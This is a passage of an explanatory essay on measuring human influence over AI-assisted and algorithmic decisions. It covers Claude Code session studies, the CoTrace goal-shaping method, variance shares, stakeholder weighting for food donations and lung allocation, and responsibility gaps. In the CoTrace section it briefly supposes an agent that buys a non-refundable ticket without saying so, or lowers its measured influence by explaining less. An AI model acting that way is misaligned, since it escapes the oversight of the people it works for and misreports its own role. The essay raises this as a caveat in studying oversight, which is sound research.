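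The study excludes use through other companies' code editors and non-interactive use, in which a program or a single typed command starts Claude Code and nobody converses with it. Anthropic says non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. Including it would probably lower people's share of the decisions in an average session, because no one is present to make decisions in those sessions. Yet a person who writes one prompt for an automated process may influence thousands of runs.

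*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of other real coding sessions, sorts whole sessions by how the user behaves. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and meticulously corrects the agent's work. Another type was the "vague requester", who leaves decisions to the agent. Users could therefore differ widely around an average of 70%.

### Nine small decisions and one large one

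Suppose the manager of the benefits office asks an agent to build a model for selecting claims. She makes nine decisions about the layout of the report. The agent makes one decision, to rank claims by the likelihood of an overpayment instead of its expected amount. Her share of the decisions is 90%, even though the agent chose the model's target.

The count also depends on how finely someone divides the work. If a session contains 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, a user with the average shares makes 7 planning and 6 execution decisions, or 13 of 40 (about 33%). If someone else divides the same execution work into 90 decisions, the user makes 7 planning and 18 execution decisions, or 25 of 100 (25%). Reporting planning and execution separately, as Anthropic does, avoids this problem, but the user's share within either category can still change with how finely someone divides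 that category's work.

All of these measurements also depend on a model's reading of the transcript. The researchers could check some labels against automatic records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model classed as creating or modifying code. But no automatic record shows who made a decision. The researchers report that their classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, and acknowledge that many transcripts may be too long and complex for people to label reliably.

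Users may not recognise some of these decisions as decisions. *Atlas* (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly gave coding agents complex research tasks, with runs that could last more than 19 hours. The interviewees said their written plans had not fully specified the choices the agents later made. One had asked an agent to draw a history of the session with decision points that could be clicked and revisited.

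### Tracing where a requirement came from

A count normally credits a decision to whoever made it, even if somebody else prompted it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, try to include the prompting. Their software, CoTrace, measures goal shaping, which means introducing or changing the requirements that a piece of work must meet, as opposed to carrying them out. It works in four steps:

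1. A language model splits each message into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. It also identifies what the person and the assistant are trying to produce, such as an itinerary for a day in Manhattan.
2. The model lists the requirements for that product. A requirement is a condition that someone could check with a yes or a no, such as including a rest stop after lunch. It must be explicit and binding, so a remark that a coffee break would be nice doesn't count. The model also records when either party changes or drops a requirement.
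3. For each requirement, the software finds earlier turns with a similar meaning, and the model judges whether the actions in them influenced it. Influence is direct if an action creates, changes or asks for the requirement. It is indirect if the action only gives the other party a reason to introduce it.
4. Indirect influence scores 1 to 3 and direct influence 4 or 5, with 5 for actions in the turn that created the requirement. CoTrace then adds up each party's scores, separately for shaping and executing.

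Suppose an assistant asks the manager whether she has to be home on the last evening of her conference, and she says yes. If the question scores 3, her answer scores 5 and both count as shaping the goal, she gets 5/8 of the credit for that requirement and the assistant gets 3/8 for its clarifying question. A simple count would probably give her all the credit.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 conversations with chat assistants about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The assistants did almost all the execution but only 11–26% of the goal shaping, depending on the type of task. Their share of the goal shaping grew as the goals became more detailed. They rarely influenced the overall aim but often supplied individual requirements, such as technical constraints and checks for errors. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

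### Do agents shape goals less than chatbots?

The researchers also compared these conversations with logs from agents that could act on their own. The table shows the share of requirements that came from the AI system.

| Task | Chat assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The system with more freedom to act had less influence over the goal, but the two sets of logs came from different sources, so differences in users and tasks may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a simulation in which a second AI played the user, and changed only whether assistants had to send a message before each action. Assistants contributed 24.5% of the requirements when they could act without a message and 42.9% when they had to send one, because writing the message gave them a chance to propose a plan.

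CoTrace counts only what someone states. If an agent buys a non-refundable ticket without saying so, it has made a decision that may matter to the manager but has added no requirement to the record. The low figures for agents are therefore weak evidence that people keep more control when they use agents. An agent could also reduce its measured influence by explaining less.

The way people give instructions also changes the assistant's share of requirements. In another simulation, that share rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user could give vague instructions.

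### Ten people look at their own conversations

Ten people planned a trip with an AI assistant and rated how much each side had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then read CoTrace's analysis of the conversation and rated the contributions again. On average, they lowered their rating of their own part in the execution by 1.8 points and raised the assistant's by 0.5. Their ratings of the assistant's goal shaping changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell, so the mean dropped by only 0.4.

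Nine of the ten said the analysis had helped them notice something new. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The study shows that people's views of their own contribution are easy to change, but it can't show that the new views are more accurate. Kim and colleagues note that participants may have anchored on the numbers on the screen.

One participant, who had used the assistant's suggestions as a starting point and picked from them, thought the tool's analysis unfairly left out the work of choosing. A manager who spends an hour weighing three options and then types "the second one" would have the same complaint.

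One of the researchers checked a sample of CoTrace's output and judged between 92% and 97% of the goals, requirements and influence labels valid. The check covered only what the software had extracted, so it couldn't reveal requirements the software had missed. The results also depend on which model is used. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, found about 2.7 times as many requirements as GPT-5.2, the researchers' usual model. It traced 77% of them to the assistant, compared with 37% for GPT-5.2. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's results were much closer to GPT-5.2's.

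The researchers also added random errors to the labels. Even an error rate of 30% changed the assistants' share of goal shaping by less than one percentage point. Real errors may not be random, though. In some of the faulty influence labels, the user had stated a broad aim and the assistant had worked out the specific requirements, but the model attributed most of the influence to the user. Errors like these would make the assistants' share look too small.

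### Varying the stages and watching the outcome

Neither method measures how much a decision changed the outcome, which requires rerunning the process with different choices. Suppose one of the benefits office's districts can use target A or B, with the cutoff at 9 or 8. The table shows how many inspections each combination would produce in a month if staff cancelled none.

| | Cutoff 9 | Cutoff 8 | Average |
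|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| Target B | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Average | 30 | 60 | 45 |

Variance measures how spread out these results are. It is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 45 here. The four distances are −25, −15, −5 and 45, so the variance is (625 + 225 + 25 + 2,025)/4 = 725. A stage's variance share is the part of that spread which comes from its average effect. If *Y* is the outcome and *X* is the choice made at that stage, then

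share of *X* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*).

A stage's share is the variance of the average outcomes for its options, divided by the total variance. The averages for the two targets, 25 and 65, are each 20 from the mean, so their variance is 400. The target's share is therefore 400/725, or 55%. The averages for the two cutoffs are each 15 from the mean, so the cutoff's share is 225/725, or 31%.

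The remaining 100/725, or 14%, is the interaction between the two choices. Lowering the cutoff adds 10 inspections under target A but 50 under target B, so the effect of the manager's cutoff depends on the developers' target. Adding this 14% to each choice's own share gives what statisticians call its total effect, which is 69% for the target and 45% for the cutoff. These add up to more than 100% because the interaction is counted twice.

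Many researchers estimate such shares by fitting a statistical model to the results. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, warn that this model can misidentify which choices matter. Their method, DECIDE, compares actual results that differ only in the choice of interest. It gives the same shares as the calculation above when every combination is available, as in the district.

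### A wider range changes the shares

Suppose the manager can also set the cutoff at 7, which would produce 60 inspections under target A and 140 under target B. The target's share falls from 55% to 42%, the threshold's rises from 31% to 49%, and the interaction accounts for the other 9%. The threshold now has a larger share than the target, although moving the cutoff from 9 to 8 has the same effect as before.

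Review's share of the variance also depends on the range tested. With the original four combinations, if staff cancel either no inspections or 10% of them, review by itself accounts for less than 1% of the variance. If they cancel either none or half, its share is about 22%. An office could therefore make its reviewers' influence look large or small by choosing which range to test.

This problem also arises in biologists' arguments about heredity. *Diversity and its causes* recounts Richard Lewontin's objection to inferring causes from variance shares. The shares depend on which genes and environments occur in the population studied, so they can differ between populations even when genes work the same way in both. Similarly, if every district uses target A, the target explains none of the variation between districts, even though it affects every inspection.

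A sensible range includes only alternatives that someone could have chosen. The manager may have authority to set the cutoff at 7, 8 or 9 but not at 2. Even then, somebody has to judge how likely each alternative was, because the calculation above weights them equally.

An older measure takes the system's design as given, so it doesn't require choosing a range of designs. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) defines the human share as the proportion of the variation in final actions that the automation doesn't account for. If reviewers always follow the automation's recommendations, their share is zero. This measure is more informative about the reviewer's role than an override rate, but it attributes the effects of the target and the cutoff to the automation, although people chose both.

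### When most of the influence is joint

The interaction is the smallest part in the district, but it can be the largest in real analyses. Saltelli, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis Unveils the Hidden Universe of Uncertainty in Multiverse Studies*, re-examined the many-analysts study of immigration and social policy by sampling from 2.7 million possible combinations of the 73 teams' choices. The choice of countries accounted for 23% of the variance by itself and the choice of outcome for 7%. The other 70% came from interactions, including 52% from three or more choices acting together. This helps explain why the original researchers, who had mostly looked at choices one at a time, could account for so little of the disagreement.

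The possible results ranged from −2 to 4, while the teams' own estimates ranged from −0.57 to 1.30. Perhaps no analyst would pick some of the combinations that produced the wider range.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, did the same for a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design choices gave 61,440 versions of the model, and the researchers measured how far error rates differed between racial groups in each. The method of dividing the data into training and test sets accounted for 37.5% of the variance by itself. The cutoff accounted for only 8.1% by itself, but its interaction with the method of dividing the data added 31.3%, so examining the cutoff alone would have understated its influence. One cutoff gave the least fair models under one method and the fairest, on average, under the others.

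Fixing the stages one after another, as in the study that gave economists the same task three times, can miss such effects because the result depends on the order. In the district, switching from target A to target B adds 20 inspections if done before the cutoff falls and 60 if done after.

### Averages, rare disasters and who is counted

A variance share is an average, so it can understate the influence of a choice that rarely matters but has a large effect when it does. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed an example with 12 yes-or-no choices and 4,096 combinations. One choice cut the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points when six others were all switched on, and otherwise had no effect. It ranked last of the 12 by average effect and first by worst-case effect. An office worried about rare but serious failures should look at the largest change each choice can cause as well as its share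 of the variance.

The shares also depend on what the office measures. Suppose targets A and B led to equal numbers of inspections at each cutoff, but of entirely different people. The target's share of the variance in the number of inspections would be zero, even though the choice of target would determine who was inspected. The office could avoid missing this effect by checking, for each claimant, which combinations lead to an inspection.

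How fair a model appears can depend on how people choose to measure fairness. Simson and colleagues assessed each of their models in 28 ways, for example by comparing all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else. For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score, which runs from 0 to 1, varied by at least 0.9 across these methods.

### Choices that nobody listed

None of these methods can attribute influence to a choice left out of the analysis. Transcripts contain only what people and agents wrote or did, and variance shares cover only the alternatives someone chose to test. Rewolinski and colleagues say that leaving out a decision or an option can change the ranking of the others, and Simson and colleagues describe the list of possible decisions as potentially infinite.

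In the district, all four combinations assume that the office is looking for overpayments. Because the question never changes, it accounts for none of the variance, although it may matter more than the target and the threshold combined. Adding the search for underpaid claimants wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a visit to recover money is a different outcome from a visit to pay it out. It may be most accurate to record the effect of the choice of question as unknown.

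### What a fair report would contain

A good measure of human influence should give more weight to decisions that change more, include influence that works through other people's choices, and show what it leaves out. No single percentage does all of that. Suppose the district now uses target A with a cutoff of 9, and staff cancel two of the 20 inspections. Its report could look like this:

| Stage | Who settled it | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
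|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The director | Look for underpaid claimants, which nobody had proposed before the report | Unknown |
| Target | Developers, from two targets that an AI agent suggested | Target B | 40 proposed inspections instead of 20 |
| Model | Developers, who trained 50 and kept one | Another of the 50 | About 20, but of partly different people |
| Options | The software designer | A phone call | Unknown, because the office has never tried it |
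| Threshold | Nobody recently, since the manager inherited it | Cutoff 8 | 30 instead of 20 |
| Target and threshold together | Developers and manager | Target B and cutoff 8 | 90 instead of 20 |
| Review | Staff | Cancel nothing | 20 go ahead instead of 18 |

An override rate would supply only the last row. The other rows distinguish people who made a choice from people who inherited one or accepted a suggestion. They also give effects as numbers of inspections, which are easier to argue about than shares of variance. The report should explain the choice of alternatives tested and say which cases it excludes, such as automated runs. If a language model labelled the decisions, people who know the work should check a sample of the transcripts for missed decisions and wrong labels.

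The report should also keep influence separate from credit and blame. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review how students had used AI for an assignment, first from the raw logs and then with CoTrace. The reviewers described the AI use in broadly similar terms, but one gave a student's work a 0 and the other left it at 100.

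## Letting affected people set objectives and weights

The district's report names a director, developers, a software designer, a manager and staff, but no claimants. Some organisations have tried to give affected people a say in a system's design, usually by asking them how much each factor should count, which researchers call preference elicitation.

### From a choice between two patients to a weight

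Suppose a hospital ranks patients by urgency and by time already spent waiting, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Patient A has an urgency of 0.9 and a waiting time of 0.2. Patient B has 0.5 and 0.8. If *w* is the weight on urgency and 1 − *w* the weight on waiting, then

score of A = 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

score of B = 0.5*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

A ranks first by 0.69 to 0.59 when urgency has a weight of 0.7, but B ranks first by 0.65 to 0.55 when the weight is 0.5. The two tie at 0.6, where the order flips.

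Few people know whether their own weight is 0.5 or 0.7, but most can say which patient they would treat first. Someone who picks A must put a weight of more than 0.6 on urgency. The same person then chooses between patient C, with 0.8 and 0.3, and patient D, with 0.6 and 0.9. C and D score equally when the weight on urgency is 0.75, so a person who picks D must have a lower weight than that. Choosing A and then D therefore narrows the weight to between 0.6 and 0.75.

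Real answers are less consistent, so the usual models allow for error. In a random utility model, each option's appeal varies around a true score, and analysts estimate the weights that best fit the person's answers. If the true weight is 0.7 and each score varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person will pick A about 76% of the time.

Someone then has to combine the answers. Suppose three people choose weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is about 0.63, which puts A first. But if each person ranks the patients and the majority wins, B comes first by two votes to one. Whoever chooses the method therefore decides whether A or B comes first, even though the three people's opinions stay the same.

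### Sharing out donated food

The fullest attempt to do this for a real organisation is a year-long project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit. Shops and caterers call when they have spare food, a dispatcher picks a charity, and a volunteer delivers the food. Dispatchers often chose what was convenient, and 20% of the charities received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) recruited 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors, with one couple counted as a single participant.

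Each participant compared 40 to 50 randomly generated pairs of possible recipients, which differed in travel time, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other factors. A random utility model converted the answers into weights. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who stayed to the end, ten decided that the model trained on their comparisons suited them better than the rule they had written.

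For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible charities. The software combines the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives a charity *m* − *k* points for coming *k*th out of *m*. It then shows the top twelve to a dispatcher, who decides where the donation goes.

Participants chose to divide voting power unequally, giving an average of 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff took part, so each had about 15% of the total vote, compared with 3% for each person from a recipient organisation and less than 2% for each donor.

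In *WeBuildAI*, the researchers ran 1,760 past donations through the finished algorithm and compared the results with the dispatchers' choices and with picking eligible charities at random. The Gini index runs from 0, when every charity gets the same number of donations, to 100, when one charity gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
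| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% | Similar to dispatchers |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | Not given |

Random choice spread the food even more evenly, so the drop in the Gini index is weak evidence that the participants' opinions mattered. Almost any rule that ignored dispatchers' habits would have lowered the index. The higher poverty rate is better evidence, because random choice would not have produced it. The researchers didn't test an algorithm built from the three staff members' models alone, so nobody knows how much the other 20 participants affected the results.

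The method of asking also affected the answers. One staff member gave more weight to income and poverty when she wrote a scoring rule, but to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She kept the version based on pairs. With only the scoring rule, she would have voted for a different policy.

### Weights for donated lungs

In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for who is offered a donated organ. Under its old rules, lungs were offered first to compatible candidates within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so a less urgent patient at 248 miles came ahead of a more urgent one at 252. In 2023, a single score replaced these boundaries.

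To help choose the weights, the network used the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare pairs of criteria instead of pairs of patients. A participant might have to say whether medical urgency matters more than being a child, all else being equal. Nearly 200 people took part in 2020, and 31% of them were patients, a category that included relatives and donors (OPTN, 2020). Only about ten were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived near Washington because a committee member there had encouraged them to join.

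The table compares two of the weights. The network estimated the old rules' weights from how those rules ranked candidates. Placement efficiency covers the distance and cost of moving the lungs.

| | Old rules | Expert committee, 2020 | Public exercise, 2020 | Score from 2023 | Score from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Being under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |

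The public had less influence on these two weights than the table might suggest, because the committee had independently reached similar figures. The public and the committee disagreed more about how to weigh urgency against survival after a transplant. The committee split the weight about 75 to 25 in favour of urgency, while every group in the public exercise gave survival at least 44%. The final score weights them equally, which is much closer to the public's view.

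That doesn't prove that the public changed the committee's mind. Minutes of a later meeting, also from OPTN (2020), record only that the results "can help inform" the weights, and the committee also saw simulations. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022), in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, simulated two years of transplants. Under the old rules, 435 people died waiting. With 10% of the weight on efficiency, 260 died if urgency and survival after transplant counted equally, and 231 if urgency counted twice as much as survival. The equal weighting gave more transplants to people likely to live longest afterwards. Deciding how many extra deaths on the waiting list to accept in exchange is a value judgment, so there was good reason to ask people outside the committee.

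### The board changes the weights

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported in October 2025 that more lungs had gone to people out of turn since the new score began. In November the network's board voted to raise the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* says the change should shorten journeys and improve compliance, though it won't end out-of-turn allocation.

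A change of five points can reorder candidates. Suppose a distant patient has 50 of the 90 points for everything except efficiency and 2 of the 10 for efficiency, while a nearby patient has 42 and 9. Under the 2023 weights, the distant patient leads by 52 to 51. If both keep the same share of the points in each category, the nearby patient leads under the new weights by about 53 to 50. (The board also changed how distance converts into points, so real cases are less simple.)

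The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, wrote with 17 other organisations that the board had overridden the unanimous opposition of its own lung committee, and that the problem of out-of-turn allocation had largely resolved itself. The committee's elected transplant recipients were among the opponents, according to a separate notice from the foundation. In Valapour and colleagues' simulation, moving from 10% to 15% raised deaths on the waiting list from 260 to 269. That scenario took the five percentage points only from urgency and survival, so it doesn't match the board's version exactly.

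The board used an emergency procedure that let it change the policy before inviting public comment. The new weights took effect in May 2026, and comments closed on 3 July. Shortly before the deadline, the Lung Transplant Foundation had counted nearly 350 submissions through its website. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the network has updated every candidate's score.

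HRSA's concern is relevant to the public's influence because, if lungs go to people out of turn when distant offers are hard to arrange, the published weights no longer determine who gets those lungs. Raising the weight on distance might bring practice closer to the official ranking, but it would do so by moving the ranking away from what the public and the committee chose.

The 431 people who took part in a similar exercise on kidney allocation (OPTN, 2022) have waited longer for a result. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) then announced a pause on all new work on such scores, and HRSA still lists the kidney framework as in process, with a policy proposal to follow.

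### What parents and social workers thought was fair

People can also help choose a standard of fairness. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about a tool like the one in Allegheny County. Participants used an interactive display to compare pairs of cases and see how predictions differed between groups, and explained their reasoning aloud. They also considered three definitions of fairness:

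- *Unawareness*: the model ignores a characteristic such as race.
- *Statistical parity*: the model labels the same share of each group high risk.
- *Equalised odds*: the model has the same rates of false positives and false negatives in each group.

The last two can conflict. If 30 of 100 children in one group are truly at high risk and 10 of 100 in another, a model that is right about every child satisfies equalised odds but labels three times as many children high risk in the first group.

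Participants slightly preferred equalised odds, but in most scenarios they agreed little on whether two particular children should be treated alike. A developer could combine such answers into one set of weights, but the result might match nobody's judgement of the individual cases. Twelve people are too few to represent parents in general, and the interviews gave the participants no power over the county's tool.

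### Public input into a language model's principles

Companies that build language models write documents that describe how the models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft one, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then turned the statements with broad support into principles.

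The public's document overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. Anthropic trained a model on each, and the model trained on the public's showed less social bias than the other in nine categories and did about as well in language and maths. In 2024 Anthropic took a principle on respect for disability rights from the project for its Claude 3 models, but it did not adopt the public's document as a whole.

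In August 2025 OpenAI described a similar exercise, in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to difficult requests. The company compared their rankings with its own rules, the Model Spec, then changed some rules and declined to change others.

### Who kept control

| Project | Who chose what people could weigh | What happened to the answers | Who could revise the result |
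|---|---|---|---|
| Food donations | Researchers, from earlier interviews with stakeholders | They became votes in a tool for dispatchers | Participants could retrain their own models during the study |
| Lungs | The expert committee, after consultation | They informed a national score | The network's board, which did so in 2025 |
| Child welfare | Researchers | They became research findings | There was nothing to revise |
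| Anthropic's principles | Participants and researchers | Anthropic adopted one principle for Claude 3 | Anthropic |

The range of things people could say is a poor guide to how much influence they had. Participants had the most freedom in the Anthropic experiment, where they could propose statements, but little of what they wrote reached a commercial model. The public exercise on lung transplants offered only six fixed criteria, yet it fed into a score that ranks every lung candidate in the country.

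The food project left out the people who eat the food, partly because they knew little about how deliveries worked and partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Staff at the charities spoke for them instead. Almost all the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to relying on volunteers.

### Does consultation just make a fixed decision look fair?

Critics of such projects worry that an organisation can settle the important question itself, invite the public to adjust the details, and then present the outcome as the public's choice. Parents comparing definitions of fairness for a child welfare model are no longer discussing whether the county should score families at all. Amsterdam's Participation Council did object to the project itself, but the city accepted its advice on the inputs and not its advice to stop.

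The food project gives this worry some support. Eight participants came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably, and one judged the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. People could feel that way about a process that changed nothing. But one volunteer trusted the organisation less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The reply is that weights change who is served, even if someone else chose the question. This is right whenever the factors conflict. Patient B, for example, is treated first at a weight of 0.5 and second at 0.7. But a patient with an urgency of 0.9 and a waiting time of 0.8 comes ahead of one with 0.5 and 0.2 at any weight, so a public vote on the weights can't help the second patient. A vote also can't help someone the list leaves out, such as a claimant whom the benefits office has underpaid.

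An organisation can test how much a consultation mattered by ranking the same cases with its own weights and with the participants' weights, then publishing how many people would be served under only one of the two rankings. It could also let participants propose factors before anyone compares pairs, and promise to consult them again before it changes a weight. The lung network's emergency procedure shows why that timing matters, since patients could comment on the new weights only after the board had approved them.

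## Whether influence without foresight is meaningful

If the manager of the benefits office lowers the cutoff from 9 to 8, another 1,200 claims a year go to the inspectors, assuming staff cancel no inspections. At the rates in the earlier threshold example, about 264 of those claims will contain an overpayment and 936 will not. The manager can calculate these numbers in advance, but she can't name any of the claimants, most of whom haven't applied yet. So far "influence" has meant making a difference, and by that standard she has a lot of it. But does that influence mean much when she doesn't know whom it will affect?

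### Influence, control, authorship and responsibility

A person has causal influence on an outcome if acting differently would have changed it. They have control if they can steer the outcome towards what they want. They are its author if it follows from a choice they understood and made for a reason. They are responsible if others can fairly ask them to explain it, put it right or accept blame for it.

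Suppose the office sets its cutoff with a dial on the wall, and each of these people causes it to move from 9 to 8:

| Person | Causal influence | Control | Authorship | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner who bumps the dial | Yes | None | None | Little, unless the cleaner was careless |
| A manager who rolls a die to pick the cutoff | Yes | Over whether to roll, but not over the result | Of the method, but not the number | For leaving the matter to chance |
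| An official who picks 8 after seeing simulations | Yes | Over the totals, but not over who is in them | Of the cutoff | For the cutoff and its predictable effects |
| A legislator who votes for a law that requires inspection at a 20% chance of overpayment | Only if the vote was decisive | Over the rule, shared with other legislators | Of the rule, also shared | For supporting the rule |

The cleaner and the official cause the same inspections, so we can't distinguish them by counting changed outcomes. If a law passes by 300 votes to 100, no single vote changed the result, but every legislator who voted for the law is still accountable for it.

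In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) discuss a case like the die, in which someone knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person has to accept that others will hold them accountable for the outcome. The same goes for a developer who knowingly lets a random seed settle people's claims.

Responsibility can also fall on someone with little control. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a jaywalking pedestrian. Nobody had programmed the software to recognise jaywalkers, and it spent about four seconds classifying the person as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It warned the employee at the wheel 0.2 seconds before impact. Chiodo and colleagues report that both criminal and civil liability fell on the employee, who had been looking down. The employee may well have deserved some blame. But the developers'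 choice of categories also affected whether the car would stop, even though they could not have known who would step in front of it.

### The argument that foresight is necessary

The case against calling the manager's influence meaningful has three premises:

1. People have meaningful influence over an outcome only if they can bring it about deliberately.
2. They can bring it about deliberately only if they know which of their actions would produce it.
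3. Someone who sets a threshold doesn't know which cases it will change.

If all three are true, the manager has no meaningful influence over those cases.

The argument draws on a distinction between two senses of ability. People are able to produce a result in the causal sense if some action open to them would produce it, and in the epistemic sense only if they also know which action that is. The distinction matters for theories of power because Peter Morriss's *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987) treats power as a kind of ability. In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), Alvin Goldman complained that philosophers lacked a framework for stating questions about power precisely.

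Weatherson (2024), in *Power*, gives the example of a phone with the passcode 220348. Anyone can type those digits, but only someone who knows the code can unlock the phone deliberately rather than by a lucky guess. Miller (2022), in *Epistemic Actions, Abilities and Knowing-How*, similarly holds that being able to perform a non-basic action requires know-how. A non-basic action is one that people perform by doing something else, such as unlocking a phone by pressing keys.

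Suppose a claimant, Mr Reed, scores 8, and the manager wants to spare him an inspection. She could do so by leaving the cutoff at 9. But if she doesn't know his score, she doesn't know that this would work, so she can spare him only in the causal sense.

### Power over Mr Reed and power over the total

The example of Mr Reed supports the argument, but the manager's position is different if she cares about how many overpayments the office finds. The political theorist Brian Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) explains how he separated power from luck, the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much that probability rises if you try.

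Suppose the manager can choose only between 9 and 8. If she wants the inspectors to visit Mr Reed but doesn't know his score, the chance that they will is 20% at a cutoff of 9 and 30% at 8. Her decisiveness is 10 percentage points. If she instead wants them to find at least 85 overpayments a month, the chance is about 8% at 9 and 94% at 8, assuming that overpayments occur independently of one another. Her decisiveness is then about 86 points. She has little influence over what happens to Mr Reed and a great deal over the total, although she makes the same change in both cases. (Barry measures power itself by how much opposition a person could overcome, so she has less power if her director can easily reverse the change.)

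She also partly knows which cases she will change. She can rerun last month's claims, and she knows that every future claim the change affects will score 8. Similarly, an official who closes a weak bridge to lorries over 10 tonnes knows what the closure will do without a list of number plates.

Whether meaningful influence must be deliberate is harder to settle. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's ideas, defines social power as the ability to change other people's incentives deliberately. He calls people "systematically lucky" when the way society is organised regularly gets them what they want without their acting. Lukes and Haglund object that businesses can constrain politicians just by operating as usual, and that owners of news media can narrow public debate without planning to. If researchers call this luck, they may stop asking who created the arrangement and who could change it.

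However, if every unintended effect counted as power, the cleaner would be powerful too. Lukes and Haglund's examples differ from the cleaner's case because businesses and media owners hold positions that keep producing the same kind of effect. This is a good reason to study an inherited cutoff as a source of power even if nobody chose it, but not to call the manager who inherited it the author of its results.

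### Responsibility gaps

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that machines which learn while in use can leave nobody responsible for what they do. In his view, an agent is responsible only if he knows "the particular facts surrounding his action" and can choose freely among alternatives on the basis of those facts. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have predicted that wait.

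Matthias rejects, in a footnote, the idea that knowing the overall pattern is enough. Even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't settle the question of responsibility.

Another of Matthias's examples closely resembles a threshold. A programmer designs a system to diagnose lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. When in doubt, the system assumes that a cancer cell is present, so it rarely misses a cancer but gives more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer can't justly be held responsible for the false alarms if people know the system's limitations beforehand.

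Matthias is right that the programmer isn't to blame for a particular false alarm in the way that a doctor who misread the slide would be. But the programmer did influence how common false alarms are. Suppose one setting misses 1 in 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 in 100 healthy patients, while another misses 2 in 100 cancers and wrongly flags 5 in 100 healthy patients. A healthy patient who was diagnosed with cancer could reasonably ask why the programmer chose the first setting, and the programmer could answer without knowing anything about that patient. Matthias also says the programmer "correctly" shifted the errors towards false alarms, which implies that the programmer could have chosen wrongly.

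Matthias's main argument also applies less well to a fixed cutoff, because the office can calculate its effect on any set of claims. The argument would apply better if the model kept retraining itself on the results of its own inspections. Even then, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. A fund could compensate wrongly diagnosed patients in the same way, but compensation wouldn't show them whether the setting was reasonable.

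### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven complain that policymakers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what it meant. They propose two necessary conditions for such control, adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on free will.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts, so that its behaviour changes if either does. The paper's example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It labelled new pictures well, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A model that finds overpayments by looking for one neighbourhood, because most of last year's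 came from there, would have the same fault.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and its possible effects. That person must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. They don't need to list individual cases or be present when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include designers and legislators among the people whose reasons a system might track. A cutoff that someone set months ago can therefore be under meaningful human control.

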